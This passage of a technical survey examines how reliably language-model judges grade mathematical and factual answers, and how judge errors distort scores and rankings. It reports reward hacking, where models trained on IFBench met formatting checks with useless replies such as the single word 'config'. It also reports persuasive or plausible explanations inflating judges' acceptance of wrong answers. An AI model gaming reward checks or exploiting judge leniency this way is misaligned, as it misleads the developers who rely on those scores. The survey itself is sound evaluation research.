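The answer key helps much less with partial credit. *RealMath-Eval* asked four models to grade 224 handwritten exam solutions by high-school students, using the reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. An error of two points usually meant that the judge had missed an important step or given credit for one that wasn't there. The table shows how often judges were off by at least two points on the students' work and on 224 solutions that language models had written to the same problems.

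| Judge | Students' solutions | Models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human grader made no errors this large on a sample of 50 student solutions, so an unclear marking scheme is unlikely to explain the judges' errors. The researchers examined 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's large errors. In 26, the judge mainly misjudged how severely to treat a mistake, often giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting. The key can show that a final answer is wrong, but not how much credit the work before it deserves.

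This is compatible with Lin's finding that cheap judges grade as well as expensive ones, because Lin mostly compared judges with one another, and judges that are all too lenient in the same way will agree. The study checked judges against known scores only on blank answers, which got zero, and the official answers, which got 99% of full marks when the judge had the marking scheme. A judge can grade both correctly and still misjudge half-correct work.

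### When the judge and the key disagree

A judge given the reference answer may not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones in four sets of factual questions. They told 13 judges to grade answers against the reference. A judge that followed the instruction would accept an answer that matched the false reference and reject the correct answer. Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

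These are the results for SciQ, a set of science questions. In the random condition, the false reference was an answer of the same type from another question. In the plausible condition, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer.

| Judge | Random: true reference | Random: false reference | Plausible: true reference | Plausible: false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
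| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

GPT-4o did no better than always giving the same verdict when the false reference was random. Judges in general often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given. To test whether they were just bad at following the instruction, Lee and colleagues also used false references that matched the judge's own wrong answer, and accuracy hardly changed. The judges could compare an answer with a false reference, but often didn't when they would have answered the question differently.

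Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced the drop on random SciQ references from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, probably because the reasoning led it back to its own answer. SciQ was the worst of the four datasets, and real answer keys rarely contain answers as absurd as some of the random ones. The study covers only short factual questions, so the figures may not apply to mathematics. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, which suggests this fault is shrinking in newer models.

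Ignoring the reference answer counts as an error in this experiment, but a judge that overrules a wrong reference answer gives the right grade, and Krumdick and colleagues saw some of their judges do this. This would have been useful on the original version of FrontierMath, where 42% of problems had errors. It does more harm on a test with fewer errors. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong and the judge's own answer differs from the reference on 5% of problems, the judge is wrong in at least four-fifths of the disagreements. A developer can avoid this risk by grading by the reference answers and having the judge report conflicts for a human to check.

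An incomplete answer key makes a judge too strict, whereas judges without a key are too lenient. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied factual questions whose keys listed only some of the acceptable answers. Of 624 answers, a judge with the key wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the key didn't list them. Also giving the judge independently retrieved facts and a structured form to fill in made it much less strict on a new set of answers, but it accepted more wrong ones. Incomplete keys matter less in mathematics, where the list of correct answers is usually complete once the checker can recognize equivalent forms.

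### When checking is easier than solving

A judge can confirm correct answers to some problems that it could not solve. One MT-Bench question asks for an x that makes 4x³ − 9x − 14 equal to 0. Finding such a number takes some searching, but checking x = 2 takes one line, since 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. Factorizations and solutions to systems of equations are also quick to check. But a quick check may cover only part of the question. Substitution confirms that 2 is a root, but showing that it is the only real root takes more algebra.

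The counting problem has no such test for 67, but a judge can try the solver's method on a smaller case. For the range 1 to 6, the double-counting method gives 3 + 2 = 5, while direct counting gives 4 (2, 3, 4 and 6). The mismatch exposes the error without the judge having to solve the original problem. The rounding solution would also pass this test, though, because its rule happens to work for 1 to 6. One bad step makes a derivation invalid, and spotting it may take less skill than writing a good derivation.

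Judging does seem easier for these models than solving, but not by much. If the two were equally hard, a judge should do no better than chance on questions it can't answer. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.39 on such questions when it chose between two answers, but only 0.13 when it marked one answer at a time. Part of the 0.39 may come from recognizing the stronger model's style, which is a fair guide to correctness on average. Stephan and colleagues note that people may find it easier to spot a wrong step than to solve a problem, but their judges had the most trouble recognizing when both solutions were wrong.

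Stronger models also make fewer mistakes as judges. When exactly one of two solutions to a grade-school problem was right, Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct verdict 78% of the time, and Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, did so 28% of the time. Larger models aren't always better judges, though. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 judged better than the 72-billion one on all three sets of problems. The models in these two studies are also old. Current frontier models can solve nearly all school mathematics and much that is far harder, so on ordinary problems they can usually work out the missing answer if they solve the problem before reading the solution.

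Judges still need the key, because the models they grade have improved too. A strong solver makes most of its mistakes on problems near its limit, and a judge of similar strength is likely to struggle with the same ones. Suppose the solver and the judge can each solve 95% of a set of problems. The judge looks reliable overall, but the grades that matter most are for the 5% that the solver got wrong, and the judge may be unable to solve many of those. The problem is worst when a model grades itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models, especially without a human reference.

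Lin's results suggest that more reasoning can partly compensate for a missing marking scheme. When judges had the scheme, more reasoning effort barely changed their scores. Without it, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differed from those given with the full scheme by an average of 14.3% of full marks at low effort and 11.4% at high effort, so more reasoning removed about a fifth of the discrepancy. Lin tested the frontier judges only with the marking scheme, and more reasoning may help them more when they don't have it. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend having a judge grade a sample with and without reference answers, and comparing the verdicts, before relying on it to grade without them.

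## What makes a wrong derivation score well?

A wrong derivation can get a high score because the judge misses the error, notices it but gives credit anyway, or was never asked to look for errors. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, and each needs a different fix.

Experiments have mostly studied errors that judges miss. The most direct experiments keep the answer the same and change only the reasoning shown with it.

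### Hiding and showing the reasoning

The grade-school test by Tu and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, was part of a larger experiment. Ten judges, ranging from small open models to Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded 500 answers from each of three question sets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA ask for facts, and GSM8K contains the grade-school problems. Six of the ten judges also graded answers to MATH-500. Each judge graded the same answers with and without the solver's reasoning. It had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, and it couldn't write out any working first. An "uncertain" counted as a rejection, even if the judge couldn't tell whether the answer was correct.

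Showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its false-positive rate on GSM8K from about 40% to about 87%, but these rates are based on only 30 wrong answers. The MATH-500 results are more reliable because they include a balanced set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, all written by Qwen3-8B. The rates below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers accepted, answer only | Correct answers accepted, with reasoning |
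|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 84% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 70% | 80% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 9% | 93% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 54% | 97% | 79% |

Some of the rise in acceptance is reasonable. A judge that can't write out any working is unlikely to solve a competition problem, and the reasoning supplies the missing calculation. That explains why both Qwen models accepted every correct answer once they saw the reasoning. But they also accepted most of the wrong ones, so their verdicts became less informative. Qwen3-14B accepted correct answers 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones without the reasoning, but only 13 points more often with it.

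Llama 3.1 8B, a small judge, hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones when given only the answer, but distinguished them much better when also given the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted nearly every answer with or without the reasoning. GPT-4o did remarkably well without the reasoning, perhaps because these widely published problems were in its training data.

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence. Their clearest cases come from Natural Questions, where Qwen3-8B got 77% of the answers wrong. With the reasoning included, Claude's agreement with the answer key rose from 76% to 84%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 29% to 8%. DeepSeek's agreement rose from 63% to 76%.

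Much of this improvement comes from the mix of answers, because a stricter judge agrees with the key more often when most answers are wrong. Claude also rejected more of the correct answers, up from 9% to 44%. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, their error rates would have lowered Claude's agreement with the key from 81% to 74% and raised DeepSeek's from 73% to 76%. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted fewer wrong answers after seeing the reasoning but rejected more correct ones, and its overall agreement barely changed.

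Even this strictness disappeared when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. The table shows how often four judges accepted wrong answers to Natural Questions from Qwen3-8B and from DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's errors, answer only | Qwen3-8B's errors, with reasoning | DeepSeek's errors, answer only | DeepSeek's errors, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
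| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

All four judges accepted DeepSeek's wrong answers less often than Qwen3-8B's when they saw only the answers, but every judge accepted most of DeepSeek's once it also saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is wrong. Some of these answers may be acceptable ones that the answer key omits, in which case the judges were right to change their verdicts, but that is unlikely to explain increases in acceptance of 51 to 76 points.

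This matters for current models because their errors come with better-written derivations than Qwen3-8B's. But judges have also improved, and a judge that can reason before giving its verdict is more likely to catch an error than any judge in this experiment.

### A lower bar for every answer

An explanation could raise acceptance by making wrong answers harder to tell from right ones, or by making the judge readier to accept any answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by testing 14 judges on questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 96 wrong and 84 correct answers, with an explanation for each. The judges saw the image but weren't told the correct answer.

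| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 77% |
| A plain justification | 70% | 87% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 88% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 70% | 87% |

Acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct and wrong answers. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to measure a judge's ability to distinguish correct from wrong answers separately from its tendency to say yes. The ability is d′ = z(T) − z(F), where T is the true-positive rate, F is the false-positive rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The average rates give 0.73 − 0.19 = 0.54 without explanations and 1.15 − 0.53 = 0.62 with plain justifications. This small increase is within the margin of error, so the explanations had no clear effect on ability. They did clearly increase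 the tendency to say yes, which rises with the average of z(T) and z(F). That average went from 0.46 to 0.84.

An explanation had to support the particular answer to mislead the judges. Generic text that only looked like an explanation made them slightly less willing to accept the answer, and reasoning copied from another question made them much less willing. Emphatic language added nothing on average. Three models rated how rhetorical each kind of persuasive argument was, and their ratings did not correlate with how much the argument misled the judges. When a solver makes an honest mistake, its ordinary explanation therefore misleads a judge about as much as one written to persuade.

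Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from accepting wrong ones. The judges answered 93% of a set of easy questions correctly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when the answers came without an explanation, and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. Telling judges to answer the question first, or to be conservative, made them reject more wrong answers on average, but the benefit varied by model.

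Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, but Luna did not do so on a second set of image questions. The results may overstate the problem for mathematics, because an explanation of an image often just asserts what the image shows, while a derivation gives the judge steps to check.

### Smooth text and matching answers

Tu and colleagues also altered the reasoning to see which features the judges relied on. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements of general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's reasoning for factual questions, which interrupted its flow without changing the argument. They then replaced some or all of the four with false statements.

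With the reasoning intact, Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of the answers. It accepted 61% when the irrelevant statements came at the beginning and 86% when they came at the end. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% and 39%, respectively. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 24% to 1% with the statements at the beginning, although about 45% of the answers were correct. Llama 3.1 8B still accepted 93%, down from 97%.

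False statements usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more had no consistent effect. GPT-4o accepted 13% of answers with one false statement, 8% with three, and 23% when all four were meant to be false.

These results show that judges respond to how the reasoning reads, since the inserted statements had nothing to do with the answer. They don't show that fluency alone misleads judges, because a block of irrelevant facts also suggests that something went wrong in the solver, which is a fair reason for doubt. The published figures combine correct and wrong answers, so we can't tell from them whether the inserted statements made judges any better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

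Judges also rely on whether the steps lead to the stated answer. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this on a published metric that counts a correct answer only if a judge also approves the reasoning. They used a program to change specific numbers in 720 correct solutions to competition and examination problems. Three judges, all able to reason before giving a verdict, then graded every version. The smallest, R1-distill, is the judge the metric originally used.

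| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer substituted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the derivation did not measurably change any judge's scores. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges graded much more strictly when the final answer no longer matched the steps, but the increase in strictness was smaller when the wrong answer also appeared in the steps.

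In the counting problem, changing only the final answer would leave the correct line 50 + 33 − 16 = 67 followed by an answer of 68. Substituting the wrong answer throughout would also make the calculation false, giving 50 + 33 − 16 = 68. Yet V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 were fooled more often by solutions altered in this second way. They seem to check whether a solution is consistent with itself more reliably than whether its steps are true. R1-distill was fooled less often by the second kind of alteration, but it accepted most wrong answers of both kinds.

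In an ordinary wrong derivation, the steps agree with the answer. The double-counting solver actually gets 83 by adding 50 and 33, so a check for a mismatch between the steps and the answer finds nothing.

The evidence about the single changed number is weaker. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used each altered number, so some of the changes may be no more than typing errors, which a judge might notice and reasonably overlook. This objection does not apply to the version with the wrong answer throughout, because its final answer is wrong.

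*C2-Faith* (2026) tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, as a judge of derivations with altered steps. When o4-mini caught an alteration, its written reasoning used phrases such as "does not follow". When it missed one, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or was valid. Judges usually write reasons that fit their verdicts, so this is partly expected, but it does suggest that o4-mini had missed these errors rather than noticed and excused them. Steps full of procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" were more common among the missed alterations, and steps with fractions, roots and sums were more common among those it caught. A judge can recalculate an equation, but it may accept a wrong sentence about method because it sounds right.

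### Credit despite the error

A judge can be more lenient with a numerical score than with a verdict of correct or incorrect. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. The problems came from six sets, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to college mathematics. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5 without seeing a correct answer.

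The scores were high before the researchers added any persuasive wording. Averaged over the six sets, GPT-4o gave 3.0, Qwen 2.5 72B 3.4, Qwen 2.5 14B 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B 4.0 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.1. Persuasive wording that left the mathematics unchanged often raised the scores by a few per cent, and larger judges were not reliably more resistant to it.

The judges could have found every error and still produced a baseline as high as 3.5, because the instructions asked for one overall score based on correctness, clarity, completeness and mathematical precision. A judge who weighted these equally and gave 0 for correctness and full marks for the rest would arrive at 3.75. The instructions also told the judges to reply with only a number, so their replies don't show whether they noticed the errors.

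Two other omissions make the study's baseline harder to interpret. Its human reviewers confirmed that each solution had a coherent line of reasoning, but not that it contained the intended error. The study also did not report scores for correct solutions. A judge that gives wrong solutions 3.5 is lenient but still useful for ranking if it gives correct ones 5, and useless if it gives them 3.5 too.

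Clearer evidence of leniency comes from *RealMath-Eval*, where judges sometimes named an error and still gave the solution too many points.

### Criteria that leave out correctness

A judge can also give a wrong derivation full marks while following its instructions perfectly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides separate instructions for rating coherence, factuality and helpfulness from 1 to 5. The coherence instructions cover "logical flow, clarity of structure, consistency of argumentation", organization and readability, but not whether the answer is right or the claims are true.

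The double-counting solution does well on this list, as it would with the commercial rating tools. Consistency of argumentation is the criterion closest to a test of validity, and the solution meets it. The solution falsely assumes throughout that no number belongs to both groups, but it never contradicts itself, so a judge would be correct to give it 5 for coherence.

The factuality instructions cover correct information and factual errors but don't supply the correct answer, so a judge still has to find the error on its own. The helpfulness instructions cover relevance, depth, practical use, clarity and how effectively the response addresses the question. A judge could reasonably treat a wrong answer as unhelpful, but the instructions don't specify this.

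A wrong derivation can still score well when a judge combines everything in one score. The general instructions that Wang and colleagues used list six qualities: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. If a judge gave a wrong solution 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, and weighted all six equally, the average would be 4.3.

A judge that sees an error may lower its coherence rating too, which would fit the close correlations that Pathak and colleagues found. If so, a coherence score depends partly on whether the judge noticed the error, which makes the score hard to interpret.

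A direct test would use problems with known answers and have judges who can't see those answers rate each solution's coherence, prompt adherence and correctness separately. The existing studies didn't do this. Pathak and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues averaged their results over the three qualities and studied the consistency of ratings rather than their accuracy.

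Prompt adherence leaves out correctness for a different reason. Suppose the prompt for the counting problem also tells the solver to show each step, use fewer than 100 words and put the answer on the last line. If a solution follows these instructions and ends in 67, changing the 67 to 83 doesn't violate any of them, because they describe the form of the response. Only the request to solve the problem distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

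Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, show that a response can follow instructions and still be a very poor answer. They used IFBench, a test that adds conditions to open-ended requests and uses a program to check whether the response meets them. Language models separately rated the quality of the response from 1 to 10. One request required the response to contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with little more than the digits 0 to 4, which met the condition but scored 2.00 for quality. Its response to the same request without the condition had scored 9.33.

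The gap grew when the researchers trained models only to meet such conditions. Across five model configurations, the average score for meeting them rose from 27 to 45 out of 100, while quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. In one case, a user asked what a piece of code did and told the model not to repeat any word more than five times. After training, a model met that condition by replying with only the word "config".

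The two goals don't have to conflict. With a reward designed to preserve the substance of the response, the score for meeting conditions still rose to 35 and quality stayed at about 4.6. The requests had no answer key, so the quality scores are a judge's opinions. But the five-number example doesn't depend on a fine judgment of quality, and the programs correctly passed it because the conditions did not require a useful answer.

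### Finding out which failure occurred

A developer who finds a high score on a wrong derivation can start by checking the judge's instructions. If the judge was told to rate only coherence or adherence, the score may be accurate for what it measures, and a stronger judge won't fix the problem. Providing the answer key may not help either, because a judge can rate readability without it. The developer has to ask the judge about correctness or compare the final answer with the key.

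If the instructions do ask about correctness, the next check is to have the judge identify the earliest wrong step and report separately whether the final answer is correct. For the double-counting solution, a judge that finds no wrong step has missed the error. One that points out the overlap between the multiples of 2 and 3 but still gives 4 out of 5 has detected the error but penalized it too lightly. The written explanation is more informative than a score alone, though it doesn't prove what produced the score, and asking for it may make the judge check more carefully.

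The answer key does more to help graders catch errors they would otherwise miss than to make them less lenient. Judging correctness separately prevents good presentation from making up for a wrong answer.

Asking a judge narrower questions can also help. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single judge that checked the answer and every kind of reasoning error at once agreed poorly with human graders, while separate judges for the answer and each kind of error agreed well.

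## What do a judge's errors do to scores and rankings?

When a judge grades a whole test, developers usually report the share of solutions it accepts as the model's accuracy. The judge's two error rates determine how far that share is from the true accuracy, and simple algebra shows when using the share can misrank two models.

### From error rates to scores

Let p be the model's true accuracy, T the judge's true-positive rate and F its false-positive rate. A share p of the solutions is correct, and the judge accepts T of those. The remaining 1 − p is wrong, and the judge accepts F of those. Adding the two gives

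accepted share = T × p + F × (1 − p) = F + (T − F) × p.

A model that gets everything wrong therefore scores F, and one that gets everything right scores T. If the judge has the same rates for two models, F cancels when we subtract one score from the other, and the true gap is multiplied by T − F. With T = 0.95 and F = 0.20, a gap of 10 points becomes 7.5. Qwen3-8B accepted every correct MATH-500 answer and 84% of the wrong ones when it saw the reasoning, so it would reduce the same gap to 1.6 points. The better model would still score higher on average, but chance can easily reverse such a small difference.

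The formula holds for any grader, including one that has the answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two MATH-500 checkers. At those rates, the rule-based checker would shrink a 10-point gap to 9.0 points, and the model-based checker would shrink it to 5.0.

A judge that accepts a fixed share T of correct solutions and F of wrong ones overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. Its score is exactly right only when the model's true accuracy p equals F / (F + 1 − T), where the wrong solutions it accepts balance the correct ones it rejects. With T = 0.95 and F = 0.20, that happens at 80%. A realistic overall score is therefore poor evidence that a judge grades individual solutions accurately. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested judges on 755 questions about solar cells, with a key calculated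 from a database of device measurements. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw retrieved passages but not the key, reported an overall accuracy of 20.8%, and the true figure was 20.4%. It rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones, but these errors nearly cancelled out.

### How the worse model can come out ahead

A judge's error rates often differ between the models it grades. In an invented example, the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both model A and model B, but it accepts 20% of A's wrong solutions and 50% of B's because B's errors are more convincing.

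| Per 100 solutions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Correct and accepted | 57 | 47.5 |
| Wrong and accepted | 8 | 25 |
| Judge's score | 65% | 72.5% |

Model A is 10 points better, but the judge's scores put it 7.5 points behind. Grading more solutions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

This kind of reversal happens only when the weaker model's errors are more convincing. Usually the stronger model's errors convince judges more often, as earlier experiments showed. Gupta and Joshi also cite a judge without the key whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it graded got stronger. When the stronger model's errors are more convincing, the judge exaggerates that model's lead. If A had the false-positive rate of 0.50 and B the rate of 0.20, their scores would be 77% and 57.5%, a gap nearly double the true one.

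Ranking reversals occur in practice. Han and colleagues compared six systems that all used Qwen3-14B to write answers but differed in how they looked up information, if at all. The best system queried the database and got 52.6% right, while the worst looked nothing up and got 4.2% right. When judging without the answer key, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B both ranked the worst system first, because they accepted 68% and 91% of its wrong answers, respectively. Since nearly all its answers were wrong, these acceptances alone gave it scores of at least 65% and 87%. Qwen3-14B was in effect checking answers from its own memory, which may be why it accepted so many wrong ones.

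Going by the published rank correlations, Qwen3-14B misordered seven of the 15 pairs among the six systems without the answer key and two with it. Random ordering would also get about seven wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 misordered two pairs without the key and none with it. But without the key, it accepted 47% of the database system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that retrieved text, and its estimate of the database system's accuracy, 66.4%, was too high.

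A judge can also reverse a ranking by rejecting too many correct answers from one model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two small models on MMLU-Pro's biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, but the judge scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it accepted similar shares of their wrong answers, 60% and 65%.

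Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because the judge saw the reasoning without the final answer letter and had to decide whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. Even so, the ranking is wrong as a measure of which model answers more questions correctly.

A judge that grades solutions by comparing them with its own answers can reverse a whole ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for yes-or-no questions when every model is right wherever the judge is right. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One model gets those 80 and 5 more right, and another gets those 80 and 15 more right. The first model agrees with the judge on the 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. The second agrees on the 80 and on 5 shared errors, so it scores 85.

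Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but they come close enough to distort rankings. When Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on MMLU against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, the ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. They also show why a high agreement rate offers little protection against such errors. A judge that agrees with the key on 85% of solutions can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction, so in the worst case only a gap above 30 points guarantees that two models are ranked correctly.

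Random errors in a judge's grading can also change how models rank. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) uses open-ended prompts with no answer key, so it compares five judges' rankings of nine systems with a ranking from human votes. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the two best judges each ordered about 34 as the humans did, two others about 30, and the last about 21. For every judge, random errors could have produced as much disagreement, so the results can be explained without assuming that any judge favored particular systems.

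### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (accepted share − F) / (T − F).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It fails when T equals F. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a positive result is then equally likely for true cases and non-cases, so it carries no information.

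For the two invented models, correcting each score with the judge's error rates for that model recovers its true accuracy: (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 60% for A and (0.725 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 50% for B. If the developer instead pools the two models' wrong answers and uses a single false-positive rate of 0.35, the correction gives 50% for A and 62.5% for B. A then appears to trail B by 12.5 points, up from 7.5 before the correction.

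A shared correction can never repair a reversed ranking. It subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same T − F, so it keeps the order and widens the gap. Fiedler derives the resulting error for one model. In the notation used here, where ΔT and ΔF are the model's true rates minus the borrowed ones, it is

error = (p × ΔT + (1 − p) × ΔF) / (T − F),

with the borrowed rates in the denominator. For model A this is 0.4 × (−0.15) / 0.60, or −10 points. A judge with a small T − F therefore magnifies even a slight mismatch.

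In the biology test, Fiedler first corrected both models' scores with the judge's rates measured on Qwen's answers. This increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 to 33.0 points, although Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. Using each model's own rates removed the false certainty, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. For Gemma's answers, T − F was only 0.09, so the correction multiplied every sampling error by about eleven.

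### How many answers to check against the key

To estimate T and F, a developer needs a sample of solutions that both the judge and the key have graded. Suppose the sample contains m₁ correct and m₀ wrong solutions, and the judge has also graded so many others that chance in its overall score is negligible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected accuracy that then reduces to

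variance = ((1 − p)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + p² × T(1 − T)/m₁) / (T − F)².

With 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions per model, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for model A and 12 for model B, whose T − F is smaller. The margin for the gap between the two models is 13 points, more than the true gap of 10.

In the paper's example, the number needed for an interval less than 10 points wide is about 200. That is optimistic as a general guide, because the judge in the example accepts 30% of solutions and has a false-positive rate of 30%, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval can extend only upward.

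A developer would get better results from the same 400 checked solutions by leaving out the judge and counting how many are correct according to the answer key. The table compares the options for the invented models, assuming the models' results are independent.

| Use of 200 key-checked solutions per model | Margin of error on the 10-point gap |
|---|---|
| Correct the judge's scores with each model's own rates | ±13 points |
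| Ignore the judge and use the key's grades | ±9.7 points |
| Combine the key's grades with the judge's | ±7.4 points |

The combined method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score and subtracts the judge's average error on the checked sample. A weight reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts agree poorly with the answer key. The gain in precision depends on how strongly the judge's grades correlate with the key's. For model A, 200 checked solutions would give about the same precision as 490 without the judge, and for model B, only about 270.

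Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased method can cut the number of key-checked answers needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The combined method can still misjudge the gap between models when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology test, it put the right model ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

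This correction is unnecessary when the answer key covers every problem, since a program can check all the answers with almost no effort. It is useful when the key covers only part of a test, or when checking an answer takes an expert's time.

### What averaging over judges can remove

Asking a judge several times, or asking several judges, removes only errors that vary between verdicts. A false-positive rate of 0.40 could mean that the judge accepts each wrong solution on 40% of readings. A majority vote over many independent readings would then reject nearly all of them. It could also mean that the judge always accepts the same 40% of wrong solutions and always rejects the rest, in which case repetition changes nothing. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction for graders that give scores, where averaging repeated runs reduces the fluctuation but not the systematic error.

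Different judges share many systematic errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. A panel of k judges is equivalent to roughly k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would amount to only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

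The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while its best member was right on 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. More elaborate ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

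Human readers also disagree about many of these sentences, so shared errors may be less common on mathematics problems. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result on other data, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. A panel that averages its members' scores also averages their error rates. If every member finds model B's errors convincing, the panel will rank B first too.

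### How many accepted solutions are correct

Developers also use judges to pick solutions, for example by generating several and keeping one that the judge accepts. What matters then is the precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct:

precision = T × p / (T × p + F × (1 − p)).

Medicine uses the same formula for the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease. When the disease is rare, most positive results are false alarms. The same can happen when a judge grades solutions to a hard problem, because few of them are correct. If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, 100 attempts contain 10 correct solutions and 90 wrong ones. With T = 0.95 and F = 0.40, the judge accepts an average of 9.5 correct solutions and 36 wrong ones, so only 21% of the solutions it accepts are correct.

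| Model's success rate on the problem | Precision with F = 0.40 | Precision with F = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 50% | 70% | 95% |
| 10% | 21% | 68% |

On hard problems, the false-positive rate matters far more than the true-positive rate, T. Raising T from 0.95 to 1 would increase the 21% figure only to 22%.

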